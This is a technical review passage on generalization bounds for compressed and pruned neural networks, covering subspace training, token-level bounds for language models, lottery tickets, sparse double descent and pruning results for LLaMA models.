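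The limit for the compressed surrogate also depends less on compression than the name suggests. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a ResNet18 on half of the training set. They then adjusted it on the other half through a list of 100 or 500 numbers, which they rounded so coarsely that the encoded list took about 0.03 kilobytes, or some 270 bits. The bound uses only the second half of the data, so the first network counts as fixed in advance and adds nothing to the description. They found that the adjustment improved the network only marginally, if at all. The limit is therefore close to an ordinary held-out test of a network trained on half the data. The random-subset surrogate, which gave the tightest limits, is explicitly a held-out test, since the examples left out of the subset serve as test data.

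The need for extra data is also a drawback. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of what remained after they had removed a validation set. In another MNIST experiment, the limit varied widely between runs with fewer than 1,000 images and improved little beyond that, so they suggest using 1,000 to 2,000. The formula gives similar figures. If the networks never disagree on 108 images, the true disagreement rate could still be 4.2%, while for 2,000 images it is at most 0.23%. Unlabelled images are usually cheaper than labelled ones. But if the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images had labels, one could test ResNet18 on them directly, and the inequality for a single network would give a limit of about 7.4%.

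For larger models, Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate to imitate the original on the unlabelled data. The originals were DistilBERT and GPT-2, two language models adapted to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Because the surrogate now depends on the unlabelled data, its description length enters the bound twice. They measured a loss with a maximum of 0.18, and their upper limits on it were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, against test losses of 0.012 and 0.010. They call both limits non-vacuous because both are below the maximum. However, a model that always gave each class a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.08, so only the DistilBERT limit is better than guessing by this measure. They also report limits below 50% on the error rate of both models.

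The disagreement count is useful even when neither network has a non-vacuous bound. Bazinet and colleagues reduced the weights of the two language models to 4 bits and compared these versions with the full-precision originals. Both versions were too large for a non-vacuous compression bound, but in the best cases their test errors differed by at most about 2 points, with 99% confidence. The same check would work for a pruned network and its original.

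## Bounds computed from the size of a compressed network

Arora and colleagues used a formula to calculate how small a network could become, without building the smaller network. One can instead compress a real network with working tools, count the bits in the result and put that number into the description-length bound. Because the compressed network exists, one can measure its error and see how much higher the bound is.

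### Pruned networks and noisy weights

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* applies this recipe to two pruned networks. The first is the LeNet-5 digit classifier from the worked example, which keeps 1.5% of its 431,000 weights, each stored as one of 16 shared values. Zhou and colleagues recorded the position of each kept weight as its distance from the previous one, with shorter codes for common distances. The resulting description takes 8.1 KiB, or about 66,000 bits (1 KiB is 8,192 bits). For a description of that size, the formula gives an error limit of 54% if the network makes no training errors.

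They then cut the effective size by 1.88 KiB by adding fresh random noise to the kept weights every time the network runs. The noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the distance between the smallest and largest weights in a filter. If the 16 values were evenly spaced, neighbouring values would be about 7% of that distance apart, so the noise often moves a weight most of the way to the next value. Accuracy hardly changed, so the network barely depends on which of two neighbouring values a weight has, and the PAC-Bayes bound does not count the bits needed to tell them apart. The prior puts a bell curve around each of the 16 values. Where the curves overlap, several codes lead to nearly the same noisy weight, and their probabilities add up. This removes about 2.4 of the 4 bits per value, leaving an effective size of 6.23 KiB and a limit of 46% for the noisy network.

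ImageNet is a harder test because its standard networks of the time, such as AlexNet with 61 million weights, were too large for a useful bound even after compression. Zhou and colleagues instead chose a version of MobileNet, a network designed to be small, and pruned 67% of its weights. The compressed network took 452 KiB, and allowing for noise in the weights reduced this to 350 KiB, or 2.9 million bits. The labels of the 1.28 million training images take 12.8 million bits, more than four times as much. Even so, the upper bound on test error is 96.5%, against 99.9% for guessing. The pruned network was wrong on about 40% of the validation images, which were kept out of training.

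The limit on test error rises with both the size of the compressed network and its training error. The noisy network got 35% of the training images wrong, but at 350 KiB its limit would be 79% even if it had got them all right. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a tight bound would need a network with 10% training error and 30% test error that fits into 30 KiB, for which the formula gives a limit of about 32%.

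### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter descriptions of networks by replacing pruning with subspace training, in which a random seed determines everything except a short list of numbers, w.

If a network has a million weights and w is a list of 1,000 numbers, the random matrix P that turns w into weights has a billion entries, and multiplying by it at every training step is slow. Lotfi and colleagues therefore build P from two much smaller random matrices, multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. In their tests, this structured matrix worked as well as a fully random one and ran far faster.

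Next they round the numbers in w to a few shared values, usually seven, and continue training for 30 epochs with the rounding in place. Rounding would normally stop training, because a small change in a number rarely changes its rounded value, so they calculate each update as if the rounding were absent. Training also adjusts the shared values. Finally, they store the rounded list with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones.

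For LeNet-5 the list has 1,000 numbers. Each has seven possible values and so takes at most 2.8 bits, and a table of the values and their frequencies takes another 182 bits. The total is about 3,000 bits, close to the 0.38 KiB that Lotfi and colleagues report. They tried many settings and kept the one that gave the lowest bound. Their full grid has 720 combinations, so identifying the chosen one adds at most ten bits to the description.

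They do not report test errors for the compressed networks behind their bounds. However, the compressed size and the bound together determine the training error, which is given in the fourth column of the table. A network with so short a description can memorise little, so its test error is probably not far above its training error. The last column gives a bound for an ordinary, uncompressed network trained on part of the data and tested on the rest, which shows roughly what such a network achieves.

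| Training set | Compressed size | Limit on test error | Training error (calculated) | Limit for an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KiB | 11.6% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KiB | 32.8% | 16% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KiB | 58.2% | 32% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KiB | 94.6% | 63% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KiB | 93.5% | 73% | 40.9% |

All five limits are below the error rate of random guessing. The paper gives the ImageNet limit as 94.1% in its text and 93.5% in its tables. But much of each limit is real error that compression caused. The CIFAR-10 network probably gets about a third of its images wrong, roughly twice as many as an ordinary network.

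On ImageNet, the subspace network's description is close to the 30 KiB that Zhou and colleagues set as a target, but its training error is 73% instead of 10%. Their pruned MobileNet was wrong on about 40% of new images, and the upper bound on its error was 96.5%. The subspace network is wrong far more often but has a smaller upper bound. A smaller bound therefore doesn't indicate that one compressed network works better than another.

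### Why subspaces beat pruning

To find out how much the subspace contributed, Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with standard pruning and kept the later rounding and coding steps.

| Training set | Weights pruned | Pruned: size | Pruned: limit | Subspace: size | Subspace: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 6.5 KiB | 47.9% | 0.4 KiB | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.0% | 3.5 KiB | 54.9% | 0.8 KiB | 32.8% |
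| CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 57.8 KiB | 100.0% | 1.2 KiB | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 50.7 KiB | 99.9% | 4.1 KiB | 94.6% |

One reason for the difference is that a pruned network's description must record the positions of the kept weights, which takes more bits per kept weight as pruning goes further. Recording the positions of just 1,000 of LeNet-5's 431,000 weights would take about 10,200 bits, more than three times the length of the subspace network's entire description. The subspace network needs no recorded positions, because the seed fixes which direction each number controls.

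The subspace is also easier to shrink. Each number in w moves all the weights, so a network can work with a few thousand numbers if it loses some accuracy. Pruning was much more limited on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where Lotfi and colleagues stopped at 52.1% because accuracy fell sharply beyond that. Their network for these datasets had only slightly more weights than training images, so it could lose a smaller share of them than LeNet-5 could.

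Solving the formula for training error gives less than 1% for the pruned network on MNIST, compared with 4% for the subspace network. The pruned network therefore has the worse bound despite its lower training error. On Fashion-MNIST both training errors are about 16%, so the comparison isolates the effect of size, and the pruned network's description is more than four times as long.

These results are evidence against using sparsity as a measure of simplicity. The subspace version of LeNet-5 has almost no zeros, but its description is about 17 times shorter than that of a version with 98.8% zeros. A sparse network is simple only relative to a code that stores zeros in few bits, and for these networks another code gives shorter descriptions. The comparison favours the subspace method, because Lotfi and colleagues tuned it for low bounds, whereas engineers designed standard pruning to preserve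 accuracy. A better code for sparse networks would narrow the gap.

Bounds that use noise also depend on how the weights are scaled, even when the function stays the same. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, consider a hidden unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying its incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves every output unchanged. If both weights start at 1, and the prior and the noise both have standard deviation 1, this rescaling raises the divergence from 1 nat to 5,000. Rouchouse and colleagues search for the rescaling that minimises the divergence. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, and it made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

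### What loose limits can compare

Lotfi and colleagues argue that their bounds help explain why some networks perform better than others, even though the bounds are far above the true errors. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network had the lower bound, in line with its better performance in practice. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional filters detect, the convolutional network had the higher bound. A network designed to treat rotated images alike had a lower bound than a standard one on rotated digits, but not on upright ones. In these cases the bound reflects how well the network suits the data, which a count of the weights does not measure.

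Their conclusion about stochastic gradient descent is less secure. Many researchers suspect that the randomness of training on a few examples at a time helps networks do well on new data. Lotfi and colleagues also trained without that randomness, using the whole dataset at every step, and got nearly the same limits on test error: 11.2% instead of 11.6% on MNIST, and 75.3% instead of 74.7% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. They infer that the randomness is not needed to explain good performance. But networks with 5% and 15% test error could both have a limit of 75%, so limits this high cannot show that the two training methods do equally well.

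### Priors trained on part of the data

A code may depend on data that the bound does not use, and Lotfi and colleagues take advantage of this in two ways. One is transfer learning, where the starting weights θ₀ come from a network trained on another dataset and w describes only the adjustment to the new task. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowers the limit on error from 58.2% to 35.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 81.3% for CIFAR-100. The best results used a w of 3,000 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for CIFAR-100, so the networks still learned something measurable from the new data. The limits do not explain what the networks had learned from ImageNet.

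The other way is to split the training set in two and use a data-dependent prior. An ordinary network trained on the first part serves as θ₀, and the second part is used to adjust the network and compute the bound. This gave the bounds in the last column of the first table, including 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier bound of this kind was 16.7%.

In all those cases, the best list had zero numbers, so the network trained on the first part of the data went into the bound unchanged. Describing that network takes almost no bits because it is part of the code. The "training error" in the formula is the network's error on images it was not trained on, so the bound becomes a held-out test. On CIFAR-10, for example, the network was trained on 40,000 images and tested on the remaining 10,000.

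Lotfi and colleagues conclude that such bounds explain little. A bound of this kind covers only the change from the prior to the final network, and here nothing changes. It therefore can't explain how the first network learned from its 40,000 images, which is what needed explaining. They also compared earlier data-dependent bounds for CIFAR-10 with a plain held-out test of the prior network, which gave limits that were as good or better. The compressed surrogate that Bazinet and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 has the same weakness.

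The objection concerns only explanation. A data-dependent bound is still a valid certificate, and it is much tighter than the data-independent limits. The data-independent limits, however, come with a real compression of the training labels. The CIFAR-10 labels take 20.3 KiB, while Lotfi and colleagues' best network for this purpose takes 8.6 KiB, including the corrections needed to recover every label from its predictions. A data-dependent prior gives no such saving, because the receiver would need the first network, which already contains information from the labels.

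### Language models, document by document

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Its loss is the logarithmic loss described earlier, in base 2, so the loss is 1 bit if the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if it gives one in a thousand. GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

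The description-length bound does not apply directly because this loss has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) limited the loss by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing. With α at 10%, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits. To handle the dependence between tokens, they treated whole documents as the independent examples and bounded the average loss per token in a document.

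They then trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, from scratch in a compressed form. The change to each chosen weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, a technique known as LoRA, and a random projection of a short list of numbers sets the entries of those thin matrices. Because the thin matrices are multiplied together, the weights are a nonlinear function of the list. Combining LoRA with the random projection gave tighter bounds than either technique alone.

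The bound for this compressed model is 12.12 bits per token, about 1.6 bits above its measured loss of 10.53 on held-out text. An ordinary GPT-2 Small had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76. The ordinary model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,500 for the compressed model. Compression causes most of the gap between the ordinary model's loss and the compressed model's bound, and the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The bound on its error rate in predicting the exact next token is 96.4%.

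Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds. With the training text held fixed, the bound falls from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 11.95 at 458 million, but is 12.01 at 849 million. They see this as evidence against the idea that larger language models simply repeat their training data. The trend is slight, and it depends on the loss. When the loss measures how often the correct token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses, the smallest model has the lowest bound. Lotfi and colleagues searched far fewer settings for the larger models, so more tuning might strengthen the trend.

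### Counting tokens instead of documents

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counted each token as an example would allow much longer descriptions of the network. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) prove such a bound in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. For each token, they subtract the actual loss from the loss expected given the preceding text. These differences are not independent, but each averages zero whatever text came before. They can therefore use Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, and then apply the usual union bound over codes. The number of examples, m, becomes the number of tokens, which is about 9 billion for the web pages on which they trained GPT-2.

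With this many examples, extreme compression no longer gives the best bound. The kind of compressed GPT-2 Small that had a bound of 12.12 bits per document has one of 10.49 bits per token, but an ordinary GPT-2 Small whose weights were only rounded after training has a bound of 7.61. That network still writes readable text, and its bound is also lower than those for simple word statistics. A table that predicts each token from the one before it has a bound of 10.5 bits, and a table that uses the last four tokens has one of 22.4, because the table becomes so large.

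The method extends to LLaMA 2, a family of Meta models with up to 70 billion weights. Lotfi and colleagues evaluated the bound on a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, using versions of the models that other researchers had rounded to 2 bits per weight. For the error in predicting the next token, the allowance is easy to estimate from the file size. Subtracting it from the bound gives roughly the compressed model's error on the training text.

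| Model | Limit on loss (bits per token) | Limit on next-token error | Allowance for size (estimated) | Error on the text (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% | 6 points | 41% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% | 9 points | 39% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% | 20 points | 38% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | | |

The bound for the smallest model is therefore quite close to its real error, and far closer than any data-independent bound on CIFAR-10. The largest model predicts best but has the worst bound, because ten times as many weights take ten times as many bits to store. The bounds for the rounded GPT-2 models also get worse with size, from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 8.50 at 355 million and 10.47 at 774 million, whereas the document-level results improved with size.

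The token-level bound also covers only how well the model would predict the next token if that token were drawn afresh after a passage in the training data. It does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to guess, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot do well by remembering which token came last time. They also estimated the bounded quantity for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak support, because the four models all improve with size and almost any sensible measure would therefore show a high correlation. The narrower guarantee fits some uses better, such as antibody design, where biologists start from known protein sequences and change individual positions. For that task, the bound for a model with 94 million weights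 was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

### Size and data growing together

In both sets of experiments, the training text stayed the same while the model grew. Developers usually increase the two together, and Finzi and colleagues study that case in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. If the number of training tokens per weight stays constant, so does the ratio of description length to data, and the size term in the bound does not change. At 20 tokens and 4 bits per weight, the square-root formula allows a gap of 26% of the loss's range. For a range of 18 bits, that is 4.7 bits per token at any model size, which is more than a good model's entire loss.

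Finzi and colleagues therefore use an inequality that depends on how much the loss varies from token to token instead of on its full possible range. The resulting bound on the loss depends on the number of weights per token, the variance of the loss, and how much rounding the weights worsens the loss. The first stays constant as models grow, and they find that the other two shrink. On this account, larger models have smaller gaps because their losses vary less and rounding their weights does less harm, even though their descriptions are no shorter relative to the data.

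### A certificate from sparse features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use sparsity in a language model's internal activity instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the numbers inside one layer of the model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They freeze both networks, find the pool of features that ever become active on a sample of text, and switch off the rest. Only the choice of pool then has to be described. The bound is the sum of the restricted model's loss, the loss caused by the autoencoder's approximation, a penalty for text that needs features outside the pool, and an allowance for the choice of pool.

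The loss is again measured in bits per token on passages of 32 tokens, with heavy smoothing (α = 50%). With 70,000 test passages, the bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a loss of 15.62 for random guessing. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 and a loss of 17.97 for random guessing. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but they are about twice the measured loss.

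However, the pool is not sparse. It holds 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features (99%) for GPT-2 Small and 16,001 of 16,384 (98%) for Gemma-2B. Only a few features are active on any one token, but the allowance does not take this into account. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also estimate the number of possible pools with an inequality that is very loose when the pool contains nearly every feature. Counting the pools exactly lowers the GPT-2 allowance from 7.0 bits to about 1.4, and the limit to about 9.3.

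The loose estimate also undermines their comparison of the two models. Gemma-2B needs fewer test passages for a non-vacuous limit, which they attribute to larger models having more compressible internal representations. But with a nearly full pool, the allowance depends almost entirely on dictionary size, and Gemma's dictionary is a third smaller.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, about 7.5 bits for GPT-2 Small. They argue that their version explains why the model does well, since it expresses the bound in terms of features. But the model is complete before the test passages enter the calculation, as with a data-dependent prior that needs no adjustment, so the bound does not explain how training produced a model that works on new text.

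## How test error changes as weights are removed

The pruning question compares two networks, and the answer can change with the dense network chosen for the comparison.

### Three dense networks to compare with

A sparse network is usually compared with its dense parent, the network before pruning. This comparison suits an engineer who wants to shrink a working network, but it does not show whether sparsity itself helps, because a small dense network might work just as well. To test this, researchers train a dense network with as many weights as the sparse network has non-zero weights.

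Pruning also tends to involve extra training, which could lower the error by itself. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights and then retrains the rest, reaching 89% sparsity takes ten rounds, so the sparse network has had eleven training runs and the original dense network has had one. A fairer comparison is with a dense network of the original size trained for as long.

Hoefler and colleagues cite a pruned version of ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers and about 25.6 million weights. The pruned version has only about 281,000 non-zero weights, a sparsity of roughly 99%, and classifies 66% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with about 76% for the dense original. It is still more accurate than AlexNet, a dense network that has 61 million weights, over 200 times as many, and classifies fewer than 60% of the images correctly.

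Sparse networks also did better than dense ones of the same size in two studies that the survey cites. In one, a 24-layer language model at 75% sparsity beat a 3-layer dense model at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Size here counts only non-zero weights, which favours the sparse network because it ignores the bits that record where those weights are. According to the survey, changing to a better architecture may be more efficient than pruning.

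Training time is the easiest factor to overlook. *Advancing Weight and Channel Sparsification with Enhanced Saliency* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity, trained for 500 epochs, beat the dense baseline on ImageNet by one percentage point. The paper compares sparse methods with each other at 100 epochs. This gain is evidence for sparsity only if the dense network was also trained for 500 epochs.

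### The usual curve on correctly labelled data

Hoefler and colleagues describe a typical curve, which they call Occam's hill. As sparsity rises, accuracy first improves a little, then stays level or slips slightly over a long range, and finally falls quickly. They attribute the early gain to the removal of noise the network had learned, which is one of several proposed explanations.

The table lists ResNet-50's errors on the ImageNet validation set. Most come from the survey. Some of those at 90% to 92% sparsity, and both at 95%, come from *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025). The higher of the two errors for dense networks is the baseline in *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2019).

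| Sparsity | Lowest error | Highest error | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 23.9% | 25.1% | 2 |
| 80% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 4 |
| 90% to 92% | 24.3% | 27.7% | 8 |
| 95% | 29.4% | 31.7% | 2 |
| about 99% | 34% | 34% | 1 |

Test error stays roughly flat until about 80% of the weights are removed, and by 95% it is rising sharply. An initial drop in error is much harder to establish. The best result at 80% is 0.7 points below the lower of the two dense errors, but those two errors differ by 1.2 points. A sparse network with 24.3% error therefore does better than one dense ResNet-50 and worse than the other. *Principled Approximation Methods* warns that differences in the number of epochs and the step-size schedule complicate such comparisons.

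The more oversized a dense network is, the larger the share of its weights it can lose before accuracy collapses. According to the survey, AlexNet and VGG-16 can lose a much larger share than the already small MobileNet for the same drop in accuracy. In one pruning study, the error of EfficientNet-B0, another compact design, rose from 22.9% to 23.9%. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) found that an 18-layer ResNet stayed close to its dense accuracy up to 90% sparsity and lost noticeably more at 95%.

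Test error also depends on the method used to choose the connections. Hoefler and colleagues observe that very different methods reach accuracies within about 1% of each other at a given sparsity, and suspect that networks have inherent compression thresholds. The results at 90% sparsity in the earlier table differ by more than that, and so do results in *ZO-SAM* (2026), which proposes a training method for sparse networks. *ZO-SAM* compares SNIP, which chooses the connections once, before training, with DSR, which keeps moving them during training. The table below gives its test errors for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where the dense network's error is 21.6%.

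| Sparsity | SNIP | DSR with ZO-SAM training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| 95% | 30.8% | 24.3% |
| 98% | 37.5% | 26.0% |

At 98% sparsity the two networks have the same number of non-zero weights, but their test errors differ by 11.5 points. ZO-SAM accounts for little of this difference, since it lowers SNIP's error by only 1.3 points. Sparsity alone does not predict test error well, because test error also depends on which weights remain and how they got their values.

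### Lottery tickets

Ordinary pruning starts from a trained dense network. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin asked whether the sparse network could have learned the task by itself. They recorded the random starting weights of a dense network, trained the network, and pruned the smallest weights. Then they reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained only those.

Frankle and Carbin found that, for shallow image networks, a sparse network trained from its original starting weights matched or beat the dense network's test accuracy in the same number of training steps. It did worse when they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. They called the successful combinations of connections and starting weights winning tickets. Their lottery ticket hypothesis states that a dense network with random weights contains subnetworks that, trained on their own, reach similar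 test accuracy in a similar number of steps.

This doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because finding the ticket requires training the dense network, usually several times. The description-length bound must also count the bits needed to specify the ticket, because the choice of connections depends on the training labels. Morcos and colleagues found, however, that tickets can transfer between datasets.

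Hoefler and colleagues list several results that narrowed Frankle and Carbin's claim. Frankle and Carbin themselves had trouble with larger convolutional networks unless they trained with smaller steps. Liu and colleagues found that, at the best step size, the original starting weights were no better than new random ones. Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in larger networks.

Frankle and colleagues then reset the weights to their values from 0.1% to 7% of the way through dense training, instead of their initial values, and this worked for networks with 50% to 99% sparsity. The revised claim is weaker because the sparse network now starts with something the dense network learned. Other groups found that resetting the weights was less effective than continuing from their latest values, and the survey concludes that nobody has shown resetting to be effective.

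### Networks that stay sparse throughout training

A network can also be sparse throughout training if training changes which weights are zero. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer start with random weights and set most of them to zero. After each epoch, their method removes the smallest weights in every layer, 20% at first and a smaller share as training goes on. It then adds the same number of new connections, giving more of them to layers where the remaining weights have been reducing the error fastest. Within a layer, it picks the missing connections with the largest recent average gradient, because a non-zero weight there should reduce the error most.

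AlexNet-s and the two VGG networks are variants of older designs, and the WRN networks are wide residual networks. Some of their test errors on CIFAR-10 follow.

| Network | Weights kept | Dense | Sparse throughout | SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-s | 10% | 12.95% | 14.27% | 14.99% |
| VGG16-C | 5% | 6.49% | 7.00% | 7.27% |
| VGG16-D | 5% | 6.59% | 6.69% | 7.09% |
| WRN-16-8 | 5% | 4.57% | 5.62% | 6.63% |
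| WRN-22-8 | 5% | 4.26% | 4.93% | 5.85% |

All eight networks tested this way had a higher error than their dense versions, although the difference for VGG16-D could have been due to chance. To match the dense networks, VGG16 needed to keep 5% to 10% of its weights, the wide residual networks 20% to 30%, and AlexNet 35% to 50%. So even on one dataset, the sparsity at which pruning started to increase error ranged from about 50% to 95%.

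Sparse training was harder on ImageNet, where three earlier methods using 20% of the weights had errors between 26.7% and 28.3%, against 25.1% for the dense ResNet-50. Results have since improved. The survey cites a method by Evci and colleagues with an error of 23.4%, also with 20% of the weights, which matches good pruning results. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) trained networks on 100,000 small images in 200 classes, with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. At every sparsity, these networks were at least as accurate as a pruned and retrained dense network. Training a dense network first no longer seems necessary to get an accurate sparse one, at least on image tasks of this size.

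### Sparse double descent

All the results so far come from datasets with few wrong labels. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) corrupted 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels. They trained LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network, on handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network, usually after resetting the weights that were left to their values at or near the start of training, as in the lottery ticket experiments.

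As sparsity increased, test error rose, then fell, then rose again. He and colleagues divide the curve into four phases.

| Phase | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Light | about the same as the dense network's | about the same as the dense network's |
| Critical | close to the point where it starts to rise | rises to a peak, then starts to fall |
| Sweet | higher, as the network can no longer fit every label | falls well below the peak |
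| Collapsed | rises sharply | rises sharply |

The critical phase corresponds to the peak in ordinary double descent, except that the network reaches the interpolation threshold by losing weights rather than gaining them. Once it has too few weights to fit all the wrong labels, it has to rely on patterns that many examples share.

In the critical phase, therefore, pruning can raise test error while training error stays as low as before. Pruning also shortens the network's description, so the rise in test error counts against any theory that equates a shorter description with better performance on new data.

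The effect appeared whether He and colleagues removed the smallest weights, used gradients to choose which to remove, or removed weights at random. It also appeared with four ways of retraining and three kinds of label noise, including one that swapped labels only between similar classes. With more wrong labels, the critical phase moved to lower sparsities, because a network needs more weights to fit them all. The sweet phase generally moved to higher sparsities and usually began above 90%.

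With no added label noise, He and colleagues saw no clear double descent on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the usual curve still holds for clean data. They suggest that the peak may be too small to distinguish from random variation, or so narrow that studies with few sparsity levels miss it. Pruning may also help in other ways that offset the harm.

The second limit is that the curve describes the network at the end of training. At the epoch with the lowest test error, the network mostly improves with pruning until the early sweet phase, with only a slight setback in the critical phase. A network usually learns the common patterns before it memorises the wrong labels, so stopping early prevents much of the damage. In practice, though, choosing that epoch would require held-out images with reliable labels.

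In the same experiments, networks with new random starting weights did much better at some sparsities than those with the original ones, which is surprising given the lottery ticket hypothesis. Both kinds had a double descent curve, but the critical and sweet phases came at lower sparsities with new starting weights. A network with new weights could therefore be in its sweet phase while one with the original weights and exactly the same connections was still in its critical phase.

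### Label noise in the SAFE experiments

In a similar experiment, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025, *SAFE*) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels randomly corrupted, and compared two pruning methods. ADMM trains the network while steadily pulling its weights towards the nearest sparse network. SAFE does the same but also looks for flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The table gives the test errors.

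| Sparsity | ADMM, 25% noise | ADMM, 50% | ADMM, 75% | SAFE, 25% noise | SAFE, 50% | SAFE, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23.0% | 40.8% | 67.4% | 9.4% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| 80% | 23.8% | 37.3% | 67.1% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 33.4% | 63.2% | 9.3% | 13.5% | 35.3% |
| 95% | 22.3% | 32.9% | 60.3% | 10.1% | 14.8% | 35.8% |

At 25% noise, the ADMM error rises, falls and rises again, which Lee and colleagues identify as sparse double descent. The evidence for the first rise is weak, because the rise is only 0.8 points and the standard deviation between repeated runs at 70% sparsity is 0.9. The drop of 3.2 points between 80% and 90% sparsity is much clearer. At the higher noise levels, the ADMM error falls at every step, as expected if 70% sparsity is already past the peak.

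The SAFE networks have no such peak, and their error is much lower at every sparsity. With 25% label noise, switching from ADMM to SAFE at 70% sparsity lowers error by 13.6 points, while choosing the best sparsity for ADMM lowers it by only 2.4. Lee and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone is a poor remedy for wrong labels. Their result fits the finding that suitable regularisation can remove ordinary double descent.

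### Pruned language models

Language models tolerated less pruning than image networks in most of the early studies. Hoefler and colleagues cite one study of BERT, a Google language model with about 110 million weights, in which performance on later tasks began to suffer beyond 40% sparsity. In another, BERT reached 70% sparsity without doing worse on its original training task. Researchers often stopped pruning BERT as soon as accuracy fell, so these experiments show little about the collapse in accuracy at higher sparsity.

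Retraining larger models after pruning takes a lot of computation, so most methods skip it. They remove weights from a trained model and adjust the rest so that each part of the network still gives nearly the same outputs on a small sample of text. Lee and colleagues tested several such methods on Meta's LLaMA models, using 128 passages as the sample. The table gives perplexity on text from Wikipedia. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as it would be with eight equally likely tokens. SAFE⁺, a version of SAFE that also accounts for the size of each weight's inputs, had the lowest perplexity in every test.

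| Model | Dense | SAFE⁺, 50% sparse | SAFE⁺, 60% sparse | Smallest weights removed, 50% | Smallest weights removed, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 6.56 | 8.30 | 16.03 | 1,864 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5.67 | 6.78 | 6.82 | 11.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.23 | 8.62 | 12.18 | 134.2 | 5,335 |

Even with the best method, the language models do worse at 50% sparsity, where ResNet-50 would lose nothing. LLaMA2-7B's loss rises by 0.26 bits per token at 50% and by 0.60 at 60%. Removing the smallest weights works well for image networks that are retrained, but it ruins two of the three language models. The comparison with ResNet-50 is not quite fair, because the image networks could use their whole training set to recover and the language models could not.

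At 50% sparsity, LLaMA2-13B has about 6.5 billion non-zero weights, nearly as many as the dense LLaMA2-7B. In the same table, its perplexity is 5.67, slightly worse than the 5.47 of LLaMA2-7B, and it also needs storage for the positions of its non-zero weights. Here, unlike in the earlier image and language experiments, pruning a large model did not beat training a small one.

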